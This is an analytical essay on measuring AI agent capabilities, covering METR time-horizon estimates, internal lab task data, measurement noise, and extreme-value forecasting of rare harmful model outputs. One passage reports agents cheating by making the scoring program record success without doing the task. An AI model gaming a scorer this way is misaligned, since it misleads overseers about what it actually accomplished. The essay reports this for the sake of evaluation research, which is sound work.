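Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The log odds of success fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length, close to the slope for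 Opus 4.5 on METR's suite.

The kind of work affected the agents' success more than task length did. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for serving models to users. If the two groups of tasks were equally long, this gap is as large as the drop in success rate from making a task about 40 times longer.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal work, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes on Google's. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models that has tracked METR's horizons, are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length.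 METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's times describe its own staff, that would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 7 in OpenAI's gap to be explained by messier work and other causes. Naam acknowledges the difference in whose time is measured but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain. His stronger point is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, since a fixed difference in working times would not affect the growth rate.

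### Where the scale runs out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until the autumn of 2026. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and the suite had few tasks long enough that the newest models usually failed them. Engineers have a similar problem when a steel is too tough to measure with the largest sample their machine can break.

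Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says that researchers more often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take humans. David Rein, also of METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

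Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent sometimes finds a way to make the scoring program record a success without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them, and the horizon is lower if they count cheating as failure than if they count it as success. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

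On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. When it asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks extend the scale, but measuring a time horizon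 requires an agreed way to decide whether each attempt succeeded, which is hardest to find for tasks that require judgment.

### A trend across models

The doubling time has held up better under reanalysis than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

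If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change those ratios. It would arise, for example, if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

The trend has been robust but hard to extrapolate. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November report puts the leading models near the top of her range, though on a different task suite. The doubling time fell from seven months in the first paper to about 3.6 months in The Information's account of the update.

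A doubling time describes a trend across different models, each built with more computation and better methods, much as a steel industry's records might show toughness improving from decade to decade. It cannot predict how another round of fine-tuning will change one model's horizon, so it isn't comparable to a law for the growth of a crack or the embrittlement of a vessel.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a million

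A harmful answer that appears once in a million conversations will probably not show up in a test of a few thousand, so developers need a different method for rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a particular kind of bad answer to that prompt. This probability can sometimes be measured even when it is too small for the answer to turn up in ordinary sampling, because the model assigns a probability to every token of a specified text.

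The method sorts the test prompts by this probability and uses only the highest. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which stretches out the ends of the scale. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the highest scores in the sample and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

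Suppose, with invented figures, that the most dangerous of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth most dangerous 1 in 100,000. Their scores are about −1.93 and −2.44, so the score rises by 0.51 each time prompts become ten times rarer. The worst prompt among a million is a thousand times rarer than the worst in the test, so its score should be about −0.40, which means a probability of about 22 percent. A model that looked safe in the test would probably fail in service. But the forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the tenth had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the score would rise more slowly and the forecast would be about 5 percent.

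In the experiments, these forecasts predicted several kinds of undesirable behavior, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained. Most measures of networks lack such evidence of transfer. But the forecasts have errors, and a line that fits the worst prompts in a sample may bend beyond that sample, for instance if a rare group of prompts triggers the behavior in a different way.

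Engineers face the same problem with brittle solids such as ceramics, which break at their worst flaw as a chain breaks at its weakest link. A larger part is more likely to contain a bad flaw, and the chance that it survives a stress s is

survival = e^(−(V/V₀)(s/s₀)^m)

where V is its volume and V₀, s₀ and m come from tests on small samples. Doubling the volume squares the chance of survival, just as doubling a task's length does in Ord's first model. With m = 10, a typical value for a ceramic, a part with a thousand times the volume breaks at about half the stress. More prompts are like more volume. This is the origin of the Weibull curve that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, named after the Swedish engineer who used it for the strength of materials.

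### Can anyone measure the load in advance?

An engineer can calculate the load on a plate, K, from the stress and the crack before the plate breaks. The objection to all these methods is that nobody can calculate the load that a prompt places on a model. If we have to run a model on a prompt to learn how hard the prompt is for it, then "difficulty" only restates the outcome, and comparing it with a resistance predicts nothing.

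Human time is a partial answer because METR measures it without running any model. In Kwa's data, the logarithm of human time explained 83 percent of the variation between tasks in the average success rate across models. Human time therefore predicts success well for groups of tasks, but much less well for a single task. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of the same length. Ord points out that some spatial reasoning problems take people seconds but AI fails at them, while rote mathematics can take people a long time and be easy for AI.

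Difficulty estimated with item response theory predicts results on single questions better than task length does, and the estimates can come from other models' answers. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the sets of tasks that different models completed. A developer could therefore give a new question to ten older models, estimate its difficulty, and predict how an eleventh model will do before running it. The load would then be a property of the question that is approximately the same for many models. But the developer must have the question in advance, and someone has to check the older models' answers. The method would also be less reliable for a model that solves problems differently from the older ones.

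The extreme-value method estimates only how the loads of future prompts are distributed, without measuring each prompt's load. Similarly, structural engineers can't know how hard the wind will blow on a bridge on a given day in 2060, so they use weather records to estimate the strongest gust in a long period and design for that.
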